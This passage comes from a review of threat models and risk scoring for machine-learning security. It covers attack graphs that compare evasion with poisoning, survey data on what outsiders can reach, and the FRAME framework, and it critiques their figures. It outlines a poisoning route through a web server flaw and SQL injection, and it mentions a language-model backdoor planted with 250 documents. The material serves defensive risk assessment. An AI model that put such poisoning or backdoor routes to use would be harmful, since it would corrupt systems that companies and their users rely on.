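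Another oddity is that when a poisoning attacker uses surrogate data, an attack that also makes the system unusable scores 0.5 more than one aimed at particular inputs, but when the attacker has white-box knowledge, both score 5.6.

### Reaching the training data through a network

The severity score treats write access to training data as a single obstacle, but an intruder reaches the data in steps, some of which may be easy. Bitton and colleagues therefore also used their MulVAL rules to draw an attack graph, a map of every route from an attacker's starting point to a goal.

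Their example is a small company network with a public web server, a prediction service that clients can query over the internet, and an internal feature store. The company retrains its model every hour on data from the store. The web server has a flaw that lets outsiders run their own code on it. The feature store is vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in an ordinary request.

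The attacker wants the model to misclassify an input and can take either of two routes:

- **Evasion**: pose as a client, query the prediction service and use its decisions to disguise the input.
- **Poisoning**: take over the web server, use its permitted connection to reach the feature store, alter the training data by SQL injection and wait for the next retraining.

The risk of a route is its impact multiplied by the probability of success at each step that exploits a weakness. For ordinary software flaws, the probabilities come from CVSS, a standard for rating such flaws. They are 0.71 for low difficulty, 0.61 for medium and 0.35 for high. Attacks on the model use the same three values. In the example, the impact is 0.33 for tampering with the model's output and 0.66 if the attack can also make the service unusable.

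Evasion: 0.61 × 0.33 = 0.20

Poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

The company should therefore deal with evasion first, even though poisoning has twice the impact.

The probability and impact given for poisoning are both doubtful. The example gives poisoning a probability of 0.35 because its performance is low, but the paper's equation assigns low performance 0.71. The equation is probably wrong, because an attack that performs poorly should have a low probability. Its values match those for software flaws, where "low" means low difficulty. The impact of 0.66 is questionable because the paper's catalogue lists only tampering for this attack. The table shows the risk of poisoning under each reading, compared with 0.201 for evasion.

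| Probability that the poisoning works | Impact of 0.33 | Impact of 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, as in the example | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 0.71, as in the printed equation | 0.101 | 0.203 |

If only the probability changes, the two routes come out almost equal. With the impact from the catalogue, evasion stays ahead under either probability.

The graph is more informative than a single severity score because it accounts for where the attacker starts. An employee who can already write to the feature store skips the first two steps of the poisoning route. With the example's figures, their risk score for poisoning is 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23, which is higher than the score for evasion.

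The graph can also help to compare repairs. The chance that at least one route works is

0.61 + 0.15 − 0.61 × 0.15 = 0.67

Patching the web server closes the poisoning route but only reduces this to 0.61. Preventing evasion reduces it to 0.15.

These probabilities aren't measured frequencies, so 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of attempts succeed. The method assigns a probability of 1 to every requirement that isn't a weakness in the system, including the surrogate dataset that the poisoner needs. If the poisoner had a 50% chance of finding such a dataset, the risk on that route would fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

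### What practitioners report

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build or run AI systems what outsiders can access. Some respondents skipped questions or chose an intermediate answer, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |
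| The model's inputs, through queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| The training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |

The survey supports the experts' view that models and training data are hard to reach. It conflicts with their view that predictions are also hard to reach, since about half of the participants made their model's outputs available. The experts may have been thinking of someone who reads predictions made for other people. The survey doesn't help rank all six levels, because its results combine training inputs and labels and don't cover sensors or surrogate data.

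A closed training set can still contain data from open sources. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, about 42% used some public data and 47.1% used none. About 17% got more than half of their training data from public sources. An outsider could try to poison those sources without breaking into the company.

Grosse and colleagues compared these shares with the amounts of data that researchers usually alter, using figures from an earlier survey by Cinà and colleagues. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, researchers altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, they altered 10% to 30%. But at most about 10.7% of participants took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources. Most took none, less than 10% or a much larger share.

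The comparison shows that many experiments assume unusually strong write access, but it probably understates the problem, because the share of data from public sources is only an upper limit on what an attacker could alter through them. If a company takes three quarters of its data from the web, no one person can write all of that data. But some attacks need very little data. One planted a backdoor in a language model with 250 documents, so even a company that takes 1% of its data from public sources may be exposed to attacks of this kind.

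If a company fine-tunes another organisation's model, an attacker who has corrupted that model could affect the company's version without access to the company's data. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from other organisations.

Query limits also make evasion harder than the severity scores suggest. Participants most often allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (15.6%) or an unlimited number (15.5%). Only about 24% of the systems would allow the 1,000 queries that an attack needed in one of the HopSkipJump tests described earlier.

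The sample has several weaknesses. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About 77% worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe. The researchers estimate a margin of error of about 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample. They also excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence about the many systems that companies have since built on language models.

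Missing answers affect the results too. A quarter of participants skipped at least one of the four main access questions, and 20.7% didn't answer the question about using public data. Participants who used no public data make up 30.3% of the whole sample but 38% of those who answered that question.

Participants could also report only the access they knew about. In the attack-graph example, the company's engineers don't know about the flaws in the web server and the feature store, so they would say in good faith that outsiders have no access to the training data.

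### Scoring one system and one attacker

A risk score can account for such differences if it is calculated for a particular system. Habler and colleagues' analysis of mobile networks has an assessor choose one use of machine learning and one type of attacker, then grade from 0 to 1 how easily that attacker could get each capability. *FRAME*, also from Ben-Gurion University, extends this approach to other kinds of system and automates most of the work.

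A language model rewords 33 questions to suit the system, and someone who knows the system answers them. The questions cover some levels of access better than others.

| Level | What the questionnaire asks |
|---|---|
| Training data | How easily the attacker could compromise the data used for training, and how easily they could learn exactly which data it is |
| Feature data | Only whether engineers design features by hand |
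| Raw data | Nothing separate |
| Sensor data | How easily the attacker could change the model's inputs, digitally or physically |
| Labelled data | How easily the attacker could compromise the labelling |
| Surrogate data | How easily the attacker could find or create a similar dataset |

The framework converts the answers to numbers between 0 and 1. For each attack, it then

1. multiplies the answers for all the conditions the attack depends on, which gives a feasibility F
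2. takes the logarithm of F and rescales it so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1
3. multiplies the result by the success rate of similar attacks in published research
4. multiplies by the attack's impact on this system, and by 10.

If an attack can work both digitally and physically, the framework calculates a likelihood for each and combines them before the last step.

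Suppose an evasion attack depends on surrogate data, which scores 0.5, and on other conditions whose scores multiply to 0.4. Its feasibility is 0.2. If F ranges from 0.001 to 1 across all attacks, rescaling gives

(log 0.2 − log 0.001) / (log 1 − log 0.001) = 0.77

With a published success rate of 0.6 and an impact of 0.8, the risk is 0.77 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.7. If someone publishes a very similar dataset, the surrogate answer rises to 1 and F doubles to 0.4, but the risk rises only to 4.2. The logarithm keeps any one answer from dominating the score, but it also makes large differences in access look small.

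The definition suggests that the lowest and highest values used in the rescaling come from the system under assessment. If so, the easiest attack always gets a feasibility of 1, even on a system where every attack is difficult, and scores from different systems would not be comparable. In the example, raising the lowest value from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the first score from 3.7 to 3.1, although the attack itself has not changed.

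The printed formula for impact also appears to be wrong. It multiplies (1 − severity) over all of an attack's consequences, so an attack with a single consequence of severity 0.8 has an impact of only 0.2. According to the text, impact should rise with severity, so the intended formula is presumably 1 minus that product.

Published success rates are a weak guide to how well an attack will work on a particular system. The road-sign attacks, for example, mostly failed against commercial cars. The rates may also contain errors, because a language model extracted them from the papers, and its average accuracy was 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records.

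### Results from six applications

*FRAME* reports tests of its method on six systems. For each system, the table gives the score of the highest-ranked attack, the score of evasion prepared on surrogate data, and the experts' rating (out of 10) of the overall ranking.

| System | Highest-ranked attack | Its score | Evasion with surrogate data | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring customer reviews | Evasion using decisions | 5.98 | 5.59 | 9 |
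| Finding malware in email | Evasion using decisions | 7.48 | 6.87 | 9 |
| Steering mobile traffic | Clean-label backdoor prepared on surrogate data | 7.00 | 5.39 | 10 |
| Ranking product images | Evasion using decisions | 7.48 | 7.23 | 8 |
| Directing satellite beams | Evasion using decisions | 7.39 | 6.35 | 10 |
| Judging product relevance | Evasion using decisions | 5.98 | 5.30 | 8 |

In the email system, evasion prepared on surrogate data scores higher than evasion prepared on the real training data (6.48). This reverses the 2021 result and makes more sense, because an outsider can collect similar emails more easily than the company's own. The questionnaire here treats both datasets as things an attacker might know, so it doesn't favour the one that is harder to get.

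Mobile traffic steering is the only system for which poisoning ranks first. Phones supply data that the network may later use for retraining, so phone users have a way to add data to the training set that most outsiders lack. A fixed ranking like the one from 2021 would not reflect this difference.

The validation is weaker than the ratings suggest. The developers and researchers who answered the questionnaire for each system also said whether they agreed that the top attacks were the most serious. Three experts in adversarial machine learning were then shown the ranking and rated it together. People may accept a plausible list they wouldn't have written themselves.

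For example, the experts gave the traffic system's five top attacks an average of 10 out of 10 for both accuracy and relevance. But Habler and colleagues never ran their poisoning attack, so the experts were endorsing an untested judgement.

The experts gave one of the top five attacks on the product relevance system only 2 out of 10 for relevance, although the framework had also given it a low score. They also recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs. Without one, the framework can't distinguish a system that allows ten queries from one that allows a million.

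### Whether the scores are more than opinion

One objection to such scores is that they make opinions look like measurements. The 2021 weights come from the opinions of eight people, the attack graph takes its probabilities from a standard for software flaws, and the questionnaire relies on what a system's staff believe about attackers. These inputs are not precise enough to justify distinguishing a score of 7.39 from one of 7.48.

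But a company has to set priorities even without measurements, and an expert who ranks the attacks without a formula is also giving an opinion. A formula at least lets other people check the reasoning. In the attack-graph example, anyone can see that the result depends on two doubtful numbers and recalculate it, which they couldn't do if an expert had just recommended dealing with evasion first.

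A company can also replace some opinions with evidence. Its records show how much training data comes from public sources and how many queries each customer may send. A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, can show whether an outsider can reach the feature store. Engineers can run known attacks on their own model instead of relying on published success rates.

Scores are probably most useful for comparing one system before and after a change, provided the calculation is sound. *FRAME* includes an example in which the company protects the review-scoring model with adversarial training. The new score is the old score multiplied by the attack's success rate after retraining, which is 30%:

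5.98 × 0.3 = 1.8

This calculation exaggerates the benefit of the defence because it counts the success rate twice. The old score already includes the rate before retraining. If that rate was 80%, for example, the new score should be 5.98 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 2.2.

A better test of the rankings would be to give experts only the description of a system, have them rank the attacks independently, and compare their lists with the framework's. Agreement would rule out that the experts had merely accepted the list they were shown, but it would not prove that the ranking is correct. To find out whether the highest-ranked attacks are also the most successful, researchers would have to try them on the systems.
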